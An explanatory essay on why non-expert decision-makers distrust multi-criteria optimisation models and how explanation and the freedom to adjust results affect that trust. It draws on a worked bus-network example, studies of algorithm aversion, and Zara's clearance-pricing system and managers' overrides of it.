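# Distrust of multi-criteria optimisation models among non-expert decision-makers, and visual explanation as a response

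## What does a multi-criteria optimisation model do, and what can its user see of it?

Multi-criteria optimisation is a branch of applied mathematics and computer science for choosing among plans when aims conflict. An analyst writes the problem as a mathematical model, and a program called a solver searches the plans the model allows, often many thousands, for those that best balance the aims. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes such problems at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, where assigning orders to couriers involves trade-offs between aims such as cost, service quality and reliability. Outpatient clinics face a similar conflict, because a schedule that keeps patients from waiting tends to leave doctors idle or working late.

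The results go to a decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to choose a plan and the duty to answer for it. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), a survey of decision-support methods, says this may be one mandated person, a committee of stakeholders or a political body such as a city council. Many decision-makers have no training in optimisation and cannot inspect the model, and they often ignore or override its recommendations, sometimes rightly. Whether they are right depends on what the model computes and how much of the computation they can see. Designers of charts, explanations and interactive tools try to show them more of it.

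### The parts of a model

Suppose a town wants to redesign its bus network. The *decision variables* are the quantities the town can set, such as the number of buses per hour on each route and the share of buses that are electric. An analyst writes them as a list, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The *constraints* are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Here, the timetable cannot need more drivers than the town employs, and every stop must have at least one bus an hour. All the plans that meet the constraints make up the feasible set, X.

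The *objectives* are the quantities that the model is built to minimise or maximise. The town wants to minimise cost f₁ in millions of pounds, mean wait f₂ in minutes, and carbon dioxide f₃ in kilotonnes. The model therefore scores each plan x, however complicated its timetable, with three numbers, f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), f₃(x)). Suppose the solver has found five plans.

| Plan | Cost (£m) | Mean wait (minutes) | CO₂ (kilotonnes) |
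|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| B | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| C | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| D | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 16 | 14 | 6 |

Plan E looks like a poor choice because plan C costs less, makes passengers wait less and emits less. C therefore *dominates* E. Plan y dominates plan x if fᵢ(y) ≤ fᵢ(x) for every objective i and fⱼ(y) < fⱼ(x) for at least one objective j. None of the other four plans dominates another, because each step from A towards D costs more but shortens the wait and lowers emissions. The objective values of the undominated plans form the *Pareto front*. Miettinen (2008), in *Introduction to Multiobjective Optimization*, calls these plans "mathematically equally good", so choosing among them requires information about the decision-maker's preferences.

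Striking out E assumes that the list of objectives is complete and that less is always better. Suppose E runs a direct bus to the hospital, C does not, and no objective counts hospital access. A councillor who favours E is then seeing a benefit that the model leaves out. Miettinen accepts that decision-makers are occasionally satisfied with a dominated plan, and suggests that a relevant objective may be missing when this happens. The second assumption can fail when an objective has a target. If a grant requires the town to spend about £16m, a lower cost is no longer an advantage, and E is again a candidate. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) examines preferences of this sort in six constructed problems, and compares choosing from the Pareto fronts with searching every feasible plan.

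### How weights turn many plans into one

A standard way to get a single recommendation is to multiply each objective by a weight for its importance and add the results. Pounds, minutes and kilotonnes cannot be added directly, so the analyst first rescales each objective to run from 0 (the best value among A to D) to 1 (the worst). Plan B costs £12m in a range from £10m to £20m, so its rescaled cost is (12 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.2. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are a plan's rescaled values, its score is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃, and the model recommends the plan with the lowest score. The table gives the scores for three sets of weights, listed in the order cost, wait, CO₂.

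| Plan | Rescaled values | Score, weights 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | Score, weights 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | Score, weights 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.350 | 0.320 | 0.425 |
| C | 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 | 0.395 | 0.420 | 0.363 |
| D | 1, 0, 0 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| Lowest score | | B | A | C |

Moving a tenth of the total weight from waiting to cost changes the best option from B to A. In money terms, the first set of weights makes a one-minute cut in the mean wait worth £0.42m and a one-kilotonne cut in CO₂ worth £0.33m. B costs £2m more than A but saves six minutes and one kilotonne, worth about £2.8m, so B is better. Under the second set, a minute is worth only £0.24m and the same savings are worth about £1.7m, less than the extra cost, so A is better. A councillor choosing between a weight of 0.3 and 0.2 for waiting is therefore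 deciding how much money a minute is worth, probably without knowing it.

Someone who sees only the words "Plan B" sees none of this. With the weight on CO₂ fixed at 0.1, B wins only if the weight on cost is between roughly 0.52 and 0.67. The result also depends on the rescaling. If the analyst drops D from the list, the range of costs shrinks from £10m to £5m and the other ranges shrink too. With the first set of weights, A then scores 0.400 and B 0.415, so A wins, even though D was never close to winning. If the analyst skips the rescaling and enters CO₂ in tonnes, emissions outweigh the other objectives and D wins.

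Ceyhan observes that scales, units and nonlinear trade-offs make numerical weights hard to interpret, and that a team may tune them through many computationally demanding runs and still miss what the decision-maker wanted. Marler and Arora, in *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, identify "fundamental deficiencies" in using weights to state preferences in advance.

Weighted sums can also miss good plans, whatever the weights. The bus example could include a plan F, with a cost of £14m, a wait of 13 minutes and 7 kilotonnes of CO₂. No plan dominates F, but it is worse on every objective than the point halfway between B and C (13.5, 12.5, 6.5), so either B or C always has a lower weighted sum. The method would therefore never select F, even for a council that would have liked it as a compromise.

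How much this matters in practice depends on how carefully people set the weights. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, report that practitioners often choose weights informally and then treat them as fixed. They compared decisions based on average weights with those from a cautious method, which guards against the worst case over a range of plausible weights. The two methods led to different decisions in ten of sixteen comparisons for outpatient appointments and in five of six for an emergency department. The weights came from language models playing patients, doctors and other staff, so the result is evidence of how sensitive these two problems are to uncertain weights, but little evidence of how far real patients and doctors disagree.

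### Before, after or during the search

With weights of this kind, decision-makers state their preferences *before* the search. This takes little of their time, but Miettinen points out that they may not yet know what is possible and may expect too much or too little. They also get little chance to correct themselves. In *Developing a set of scales to assess interactive multiobjective optimisation methods*, Tulenvuo (2024) describes the decision-maker receiving one solution and either accepting or rejecting it.

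Decision-makers can instead apply their preferences *after* the search. The solver computes as much of the Pareto front as it can, and the decision-maker picks from it. The town council would see A, B, C and D side by side and could ask whether six minutes are worth £2m. This is easy with four plans, but Osika and colleagues note that a problem with five objectives can produce hundreds of solutions, when most decision-makers want a single one. They also note that the trade-offs can overwhelm people with as few as three or four objectives. Analysts therefore sometimes prune the set to a few representative plans, an approach that *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) treats as a separate category. Pruning shortens the list but adds another rule, usually somebody else's, about which plans the decision-maker sees.

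The remaining option is for the decision-maker to state preferences *during* the search. The solver shows one or a few plans, the decision-maker responds, for instance by setting a target value for each objective (a reference point), and the solver searches again. The council might see B, ask for a wait of no more than 12 minutes, receive C, and learn that the request costs £3m. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016), in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, count learning as a main advantage, because people discover which wishes are attainable and may revise their preferences. The solver also has to compute only the part of the front that interests them, but the method requires more effort from them.

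Interaction alone does not make the process transparent. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning*, Quadt, Čule and colleagues (2026) address the complaint that most interactive methods are black boxes, in which people state preferences and get a solution without knowing how their preferences led to it.

### What the user cannot see

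The user may not see how the analyst formulated the problem, how the solver searched, or which other plans were available. Explaining one of these reveals little about the others.

The formulation includes the variables, constraints, objectives, weights and data. In the bus example, mean wait would be calculated from estimates of passenger numbers and traffic, and a mistake in those estimates would distort every plan on the front, however long the solver ran. Miettinen and colleagues warn that the real Pareto set may remain unknown when an objective function only approximates the true one, or when the model leaves an objective out. The formulation is also the easiest part to explain in plain language, since the variables stand for things such as buses per hour. Even so, practitioners often see the model as a black box, according to Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), whose *OptiChat*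 system answers questions about optimisation models. They note that specialists routinely build the models that practitioners without that training use.

The search is harder to inspect. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018) describes modern solvers as very complex and often non-deterministic, so two runs may differ. The solvers also work on an internal representation that, according to the paper, even specialists struggle to understand. A search can also miss better plans without any visible sign. Miettinen gives the example of evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate plans over many generations. If the search stops too early, the plans it returns are undominated only among the candidates it has reached. If the town's solver had missed plan C, plan E would have appeared on the front.

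When a model recommends a single plan, its user sees nothing of the others. Osika and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who receives the solution of a single-score model typically knows only its score. A bus manager would understand that C would cut emissions by three kilotonnes for £3m, but B's score of 0.350 would mean nothing to them.

Research on automated planning, a neighbouring field in which programs work out sequences of actions, makes similar distinctions. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, separate explanations of the algorithm, of the model and of the plan. People who design algorithms need to see inside the search to debug it, while end users typically care more about explanations that hold whatever algorithm produced the plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model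 Restrictions* (2021) traces users' questions about a plan to two sources, a difference between the user's picture of the problem and the system's, and people's limited ability to reason through the consequences. A manager who asks "why not C?" may think that the weights undervalue emissions, or may accept the weights but be unable to work out how they lead to the result. In the first case the manager needs to see the formulation, and perhaps to change it, while in the second a comparison of the two plans may be enough.

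### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is someone with no training in optimisation, however well they know the job. Miettinen assumes a decision-maker who is "an expert in the problem domain" and need not know the methods, with an analyst available to handle the mathematics. The director who has run the town's buses for twenty years is a non-expert in this sense, and so are the logistics coordinators whom Chen and colleagues have in mind. An engineer who understands solvers well may also be a decision-maker, but a model that can't be inspected is less of a problem for that person.

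Non-experts can judge some things well. Liu and colleagues note that people who know the field can readily tell which of two solutions is better if the objective is well defined, though they find it hard to know whether a still better one exists. With several objectives, the comparison is less simple because "better" depends on preferences, but the decision-maker is still entitled to make it.

### Trust and its calibration

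Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. The review distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but leave it switched off because there is no time to engage it. A manager may follow a recommendation because head office expects it, without trusting it. Adherence, the rate at which people follow a system's recommendations when they are free not to, is therefore imperfect evidence of trust.

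*Calibration* is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the system can do. Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it may lead to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-trust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it may lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call under-trust "distrust", but in ordinary speech distrust may be deserved, and low trust in a bad model is well calibrated. A tool that raises everyone's trust, whatever the quality of the model, therefore does not improve calibration.

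Lee and See name three grounds for trust. *Performance* is how reliably the system has achieved the user's goals. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why it was built and whether people are using it as the designers intended. For the bus model, performance would mean that waiting times under earlier plans matched the predictions. Process would mean that the method of search and scoring makes sense for this town. Purpose would mean that a model designed for ordinary timetables is being used for them, and not to plan an evacuation.

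Optimisation makes it hard to base trust on the first two grounds. A town rarely redesigns its network, so there may be no record to consult, and a user who sees only one plan has nothing to compare it with. Liu and colleagues describe the search as beyond most people's understanding. Trust can then depend mostly on purpose, or on the reputation of whoever built the model, and Lee and See report that trust based on a single ground can be volatile.

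They add that trust can be more or less *specific*, attaching to the whole system or to particular functions of it. The council might have excellent reasons to believe that the solver found the lowest score, but none to believe that the weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 reflect what the town's residents want. If it rejects Plan B because of the weights, a proof that the solver works correctly does not answer the objection.

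## Why do people distrust a recommendation they cannot check?

If a council rejects Plan B because of its weights, an analyst can answer that specific objection by changing them. Other people have doubts that new weights would not settle. Vincalek, Walton and Evans (2021), in *It's the Journey Not the Destination*, surveyed 23 people with varying experience of engineering design about genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary search. When asked whether they trusted designs from automated optimisation, 76% of those who answered expressed some lack of trust. One engineer called blind trust "a bad approach". In reply to another question, a student and an engineer said they feared for their jobs. The researchers were surprised that answers differed little between beginners and experienced engineers.

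The survey is small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and emails. The open questions were optional, so the 76% refers to fewer than 23 people. That figure also includes ordinary caution, such as checking a design before building it. The survey shows that doubt was common in this group, but not how much of it was excessive.

### A gap between the user's reasoning and the model

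A manager who has run buses for twenty years has a picture of what makes a timetable good, even if the manager has never put it into words. Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2006), in *How Feedback Can Improve Managerial Evaluations of Model-based Marketing Decision Support Systems*, call this picture a mental model. They compare it with the model inside the software and with the true process that produces results in the world, which nobody observes completely. This gives three gaps:

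- Gap 1 lies between the user's mental model and the system's model, and affects whether people adopt the system.
- Gap 2 lies between the system's model and the true process, and affects how well the system performs.
- Gap 3 lies between the user's mental model and the true process, and affects how well the user performs.

When the gap between the user's judgement and the system's model (Gap 1) is wide, the user favours one decision and the system recommends another. This conflict makes the user uncertain, and a cautious manager rates the system lower because of that uncertainty, however good the system is. Specialists mostly try to narrow the gap between the model and reality (Gap 2) by making models more accurate, which does nothing to close Gap 1. If Gap 2 is small, users who adopt the system's reasoning also narrow the gap between their own judgement and reality (Gap 3), but if it is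 large, they learn the system's mistakes. Kayande and colleagues assume throughout that Gap 2 is small.

They tested the idea on 81 MBA students, who played the manager of a charity's mailing campaign. The charity had a database of 200,000 invented past donors. Four characteristics determined how likely each donor was to give again: how often they had given (which counted most), their age, how recently they had given, and how much. Each student rated 20 donors from 0 to 100. The software worked out from the ratings how much weight the student gave each characteristic, then applied those weights to the whole database to choose who would get a letter. A letter cost $2 and a donation brought in $20, so it paid to write to anyone with more than a 10% chance of giving.

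The students practised on the same 20 donors ten times. After each attempt, everyone saw the revenue their ratings would produce, for example $76,654. One group also saw the most anyone could raise from the database, such as $99,934. Another received corrections, for instance that they were overestimating the importance of frequency. A third group received both, and a control group received neither. All the students then rated the practice donors for a campaign that affected their pay, followed by 20 new donors without help from the system.

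The researchers measured the distance between a student's weights and the true ones as D = √Σωⱼ(β′ⱼ − βⱼ)², where βⱼ is the true weight of characteristic j, β′ⱼ is the student's weight, and ωⱼ makes errors on important characteristics count for more. They call the fall in D between the first practice attempt and the new donors "deep learning", meaning a lasting change in the student's mental model and unrelated to neural networks. They dropped nine students whose first ratings followed no consistent pattern, which left 72.

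| Feedback | Students | Lasting change in mental model | Campaign result, practice donors | Campaign result, new donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 0.25 | $76,328 | $61,583 |
| Possible gain | 18 | 5.34 | $77,860 | $62,301 |
| Corrections | 20 | 5.40 | $84,226 | $62,778 |
| Both | 18 | 12.45 | $85,118 | $76,402 |

Students who received only corrections did almost as well on the practice donors as those who received both kinds of feedback. On new donors they did barely better than the control group, so they had apparently followed the corrections without learning the reasons for them. Their questionnaire answers were consistent with this, since corrections made students feel better guided but lowered the effort they reported. Telling them the possible gain raised reported effort but did not make them feel better guided.

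In the journal version, *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, Kayande, de Bruyn and colleagues (2009) conclude that the two kinds of feedback change mental models in tandem and that each has "little effect" alone. The averages from 2006 only partly support this. Compared with the control group, showing people the possible gain added 5.09 points and giving them corrections added 5.15, a total of 10.24, while doing both added 12.20. With groups of 16 to 20 people, a difference of two points could easily be chance. The better evidence that each kind needs the other is a statistical model in which learning rose with the combination of effort and guidance, but not with either alone.

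Students whose mental models had changed more were also more willing to recommend the system, with a gain of 12 points corresponding to about half a point on a five-point scale. How much money they earned made no significant difference. Being willing to recommend a system in a laboratory is different from using it at work, where, as the researchers point out, managers may hold much stronger beliefs.

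The task also had a single objective, revenue. The donors' behaviour provided a correct answer, so the software could show students that they overestimated frequency. No data can show in the same way that a council overestimates the value of a minute's wait. A system can show that the council's weights differ from the model's, but the council may be entitled to keep its own.

### No way to tell whether a better plan exists

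People who receive a single optimised plan usually don't know whether a better result was possible, even if they know the field well. A forecast of $76,654 looks respectable to someone who doesn't know that $99,934 was possible. One manager in the survey by Vincalek and colleagues thought that finding the best design was "highly unlikely", although one could get quite close.

People who can't judge the quality of a result may judge the system by something else. In a 2014 article for the Rotterdam School of Management, Berend Wierenga describes two experiments on software for creative marketing work. Participants came up with ideas for a business problem in one and designed a campaign in the other. Neither experiment found that people gave higher ratings to software that improved their performance, and some of the correlations between performance and ratings were negative. Participants tended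 to rate the software more highly when they finished sooner. These systems were not optimisers, and creative quality is harder to observe than a delivery cost, but people who use an optimiser may also notice its speed more easily than the quality of its plans.

People may also prefer a method they can follow. *A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (Guckert, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of planning a route by always driving to the nearest customer not yet visited. Every step has an obvious reason, but the routes are poor. Evolutionary search can find better routes through random changes and selection, but nobody can justify each of its steps in the same way. A planner who trusts only the first method will choose the worse route.

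Letting people compare results for themselves may help. Kayande and colleagues cite Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that introduced new instructions for cutting tree stems. Its foremen used a simulator to cut a sample of stems by their old instructions and then by the new ones, and could try any other pattern they liked. This let them see the difference without understanding the algorithm. The people who introduced the system, who had an interest in the project, reported that the foremen "readily embraced" the new instructions once they had seen their value. The system's only aim, however, was profit.

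### What the model leaves out

A plan with the best possible score may still be unusable if the analyst did not know about a condition it has to meet. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models in fields such as manufacturing, logistics and health care. A transport analyst told them that "99% of the time" customers find something missing from the first model. The customer explains that the plan is impossible, and the analyst replies that nobody had mentioned the problem. The figure is one person's impression, but other interviewees also described returning to clients and revising their models.

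Clients often begin with vague or contradictory descriptions of what they want. The knowledge an analyst needs is spread among business leaders, engineers and the people who do the work, and the last group can be hard to reach. The data may also be incomplete. A plan can bring out knowledge that did not come up in earlier meetings, because it gives people something specific to criticise. One interviewee, a software engineer in education, said that showing people a proposed solution was "kind of the best way" to get them to look at it critically.

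Users who suspect that a model has left something out are therefore often right, like the councillor who knows that Plan E runs a direct bus to the hospital. Their suspicion is useful if an analyst is there to hear it. A data scientist in manufacturing told Lawless and colleagues that stakeholders whom developers leave behind "have zero trust in the model". An optimisation consultant feared instead that untrained people would build models with automated tools, get a wrong answer and not realise.

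These views come from people who build models, so they give only a second-hand account of decision-makers. *AutoDOViz* (2023) reports interviews with six more practitioners, all with extensive industry experience, and suggests that the people involved in a project may need different amounts of detail about how it works. Zuzanna Osika, lead author of the survey of decision-support methods, interviewed decision-makers themselves about what they need explained, but her project description, *Understanding decision-maker's needs in the multi-objective decision making (human-AI interactions)*, gives no findings from the interviews.

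### Having to answer for the choice

A manager may think a plan is good and still be unable to defend it. Quadt and colleagues argue that in critical decisions, people must be able to understand and justify the choice as well as trust it. They give the example of policy during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to weigh deaths against economic damage and psychological harm. Few of the people affected would accept a policy just because a solver gave it the best score.

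There is little evidence that this pressure leads people to reject optimised plans. In the survey by Vincalek and colleagues, one manager named "process credibility" as a barrier and described having to prove to colleagues that a process works. Two managers who disliked evolutionary algorithms said it is hard to convince stakeholders of the benefits of any new process. Kayande and colleagues suggest that a junior manager may ignore a system's recommendation because it contradicts what a senior manager believes, or because following it would need a larger budget. They propose this as a research question but did not test it.

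Consulting a model may also damage a professional's reputation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, cite 2013 research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. If patients or voters react this way, a doctor or an official has a reason to avoid even an accurate model.

### Losing confidence after an error

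Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies with 2,367 participants to find out why people choose human forecasts when a statistical formula predicts better. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used application information to predict how well real business students had done. Some participants first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Others saw a statistical model's results, or both the model's results and their own, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

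Participants who had seen the model's results had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it do better than the human forecaster. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies, but it still made mistakes, and people lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake. The researchers call this reluctance to use the model *algorithm aversion*. Pride in one's own judgement does not fully explain it, because the effect also appeared in a study where participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

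People can check a forecast against what happened, but they cannot check whether an optimised plan was the best choice. If a town adopts Plan B and the buses run late, passengers notice, but nobody finds out how late the buses would have been under Plan C. The participants in these studies turned against the model despite evidence that the alternative was worse, and a town will seldom have such evidence. However, the participants were wrong to abandon the model because the researchers knew it was better, and a town cannot assume that its own model is better than the alternative.

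In a second paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a remedy. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts.

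Participants who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.71 on average. Those who could make changes also forecast more accurately than those who could not, mainly because fewer of them gave up on the model. In later studies, as many people used the model when they could adjust its forecasts very slightly as when they could adjust them more, and people who could adjust forecasts kept more of their confidence after the model made a mistake.

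Letting people adjust a plan slightly is harder than letting them adjust a number. Moving one bus may leave another route without a driver, so the software has to solve the problem again with that change in place. The stakes in the experiment were also low, with a bonus of up to $5, so the results are a poor guide to the behaviour of store managers at the fashion chain Zara, who could override a model's prices for real stock.

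### When people prefer the algorithm

People do not always distrust a recommendation they cannot check. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they could not see how the algorithm worked. The experiments measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice. For example, someone who first guessed 100, received advice of 140 and settled on 110 had moved a quarter of the way.

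The two sets of findings are compatible, since Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion above all in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. People were also more averse to algorithms for subjective tasks that seem to require human insight, according to a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues cited in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research showing that aversion is often stronger among experts in a field. The same review also describes the opposite problem, in which consumers relied too heavily on automated recommendations and made worse purchases.

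High stakes may also increase aversion. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) infers this by comparing Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on university admissions with Logg and colleagues' experiments, which included predicting which songs would be popular. The inference is weak because the two groups of experiments differed in other ways, including what participants knew about the algorithm's past mistakes.

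Choosing between cost, waiting time and emissions is partly subjective, the person choosing usually knows the field, and the consequences can be serious. The evidence therefore suggests that algorithm aversion will be more common than appreciation in these decisions. However, this extrapolates from experiments in which people predicted single numbers, and a council that has never seen its model fail may well trust it too much.

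### Good plans that look wrong

People can also judge a plan by whether it resembles plans they know. Guckert and colleagues hypothesise that experts trust a plan more when it contains patterns they expect and the algorithm also rates it highly, but they did not test this. Their main example is parcel delivery from small depots in a city, where bicycle couriers and people on foot replace some of the vans. A planner might expect two neighbouring customers to be consecutive stops on a route, or a customer in a pedestrian street to receive parcels by bicycle. Finding these patterns would suggest to the planner that the algorithm had accounted for the same factors.

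If they are right, people may be least willing to accept the best plan. They describe a delivery planner who believes that a van should always deliver when it passes a customer. An algorithm finds a better plan in which a van drives past a customer, perhaps because a courier will serve that street later. The planner will very likely reject it because it breaks a familiar rule and the planner can't see how the algorithm found it. A mediocre plan full of familiar features may also look more reliable than it is.

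Guckert and colleagues suggest letting planners write down the patterns they expect, such as "customer 2 gets a bicycle delivery". The software could then report what share of these patterns each plan contains. The researchers advise caution about adding this share to the score that guides the search, because the algorithm might then settle on plans that match the planner's prejudices when better ones exist. A safer use is to show the planner good plans that lack an expected pattern. Someone who insists on a bicycle for customer 2 may discover that a courier on foot would keep emissions just as low. The planner can then revise the expectation or explain why the bicycle is necessary, which would reveal a condition missing from the model.

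### What a view into the model can change

Distrust may not come mainly from a model's opacity, since in one experiment showing people how the model worked did not clearly make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. About half of them saw charts of how each factor raised or lowered the model's predictions. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% of people with charts used it, compared with 60.2% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who used the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

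Charts could still be useful. Participants saw them once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the charts showed general patterns but did not explain particular predictions. Participants who saw charts also made slightly smaller errors, and the researchers calculate that a study would need 1,289 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people will accept a model once they can see how it works.

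Seeing inside the model should help users most when they lack specific information, such as the weights. But the students' results with corrections alone suggest that people may not take in such information unless they also see what they could gain from it. Showing a councillor the other plans on the Pareto front would let them check whether any is preferable, but would not reveal a plan the solver had missed. Liu and colleagues' trust experiments at Monash University addressed this difficulty of judging a solver's quality.

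If a model leaves something out, looking inside it may rightly reduce trust. A councillor who finds no mention of the hospital in the list of objectives now has a better reason to reject Plan B, and only changing the model can remove that reason. An explanation also gives a manager something to tell colleagues, but it can't make a superior accept the plan or stop the public from disapproving of decisions made with an algorithm.

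Errors are perhaps the hardest case. An explanation might show that buses ran late because of a bad traffic estimate and that the search was sound, which would tell the town what to fix. But the participants who abandoned the better forecaster had already seen its results, and in the later experiments, letting people change a forecast did more to keep them using the model than showing them how it worked.

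## What happens when managers are free to override the model?

Companies that use optimisation models often let managers change the results, partly because unsupervised software can make expensive mistakes. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a textbook that pricing software listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny. Company records show how managers use this freedom when their decisions affect real stock, real customers and their own pay.

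Most of these systems optimise a single objective, such as revenue, so the results apply to multi-criteria models only by analogy. Like a shop manager, a council may override its model out of habit or because it has information the model lacks. But a manager can eventually tell from sales figures whether a price was too low, while no data can settle how much weight a council should give each criterion.

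### A pricing system that managers often ignored

The Spanish fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager for each country sets the prices, usually once a week, with help from a small committee. Items of the same kind that had the same regular price form a category, and their prices change together. Prices may only fall, and once two categories reach the same price, their prices stay equal for the rest of the sale.

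Managers used to work from a weekly report on stock and sales, which included the date each category would sell out at its current rate. They cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale, or if they wanted to merge two categories so that they had one fewer price to set. They usually aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

In 2008 Zara introduced a system that forecasts demand and calculates the prices that should bring in the most revenue. These can differ from the prices that sell all the stock. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. At €40 it sells 80 of them and takes €3,200, while at €30 it sells all 100 and takes €3,000. A manager who wants to sell every coat will choose €30, and the shop will take €200 less.

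A pilot of Zara's pricing system in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then extended the system to other countries but left the final decision to managers. Because their bonuses depended on revenue, the company expected them to follow the recommendations, but they often didn't. In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices, set a lower price in 22.6% of cases and set a higher one in 16.4%. In franchise countries, where another firm owned the stores, managers accepted only 46.4% and went lower in 38.5% of cases. Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%.

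Other companies have had worse results. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics firm whose experts were overriding an inventory system more than 80% of the time a year after the firm introduced it.

### Stock, speed and the number of prices

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed about 22,000 pricing decisions from the winter 2010 sale to find out why managers overrode the model. They estimated how likely a manager was to depart from the recommended price, and by how much, allowing for differences between countries, weeks and types of clothing.

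Managers were more likely to override the system when stock was selling slowly. For each extra week the stock would last, the chance of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points in own-store countries, where the average was 39.0%, and by about 1.0 point among franchises, where the average was 53.6%. When managers overrode the system, they tended to cut prices further than it advised and to merge more categories, both of which the old rules would have led them to do.

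The researchers' explanation is that stock and speed of sale were more salient than revenue, so they attracted more attention. Managers could see unsold coats, but they had only a forecast of future revenue. The designers had also modelled the new screen on the old reports, which kept the old measures prominent. The data also fit another explanation, that managers doubted the forecasts for slow-selling goods in particular. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca accept that such records cannot prove which bias, if any, caused a decision.

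Having more prices to set had opposite effects in the two kinds of country. With each extra category in a group of products, own-store managers became 2.6 points more likely to override, perhaps because they merged categories to simplify the job. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to override, although the evidence for this is weaker. They may have left the harder problems to the software. If so, their higher adherence reflected a heavy workload and is poor evidence that they trusted the system more.

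### What a reference value added

Zara then changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In the summer 2011 sale it began showing managers a measure called Y, which is clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. If stock worth €1 million at regular prices brings in €400,000, Y is 40. In summer 2012 Zara added a reference value, the same manager's Y for the same group of products in the same week of the previous year.

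Every country received both changes at the same time, so there was no group of managers without them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period. In an invented example, adherence rises from 45% to 60% among franchises and from 60% to 65% in own-store countries. The franchises gained 15 points, but 5 may come from something that affected everyone, such as a better forecast, so the estimated effect on franchises is 15 − 5 = 10 points. The subtraction is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new display.

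Own-store managers served as the comparison group because they had helped improve the screen, while franchise managers received the changes from outside. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* adds that own-store managers had begun to consider Y before it appeared on the screen.

Showing Y alone had no significant effect. The estimates were between 1 and 2 points, with margins of error that easily included zero. After Zara added the reference value, adherence among franchises rose by about 9.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 46.4%. The managers had apparently found a figure such as 40 hard to interpret without another to compare it with. Similarly, the students in Kayande and colleagues' study learned little from their own revenue until they also saw how much was possible. Zara's reference value was less informative than the students', since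 managers could use it to see whether they were beating last year but not how much better they could have done.

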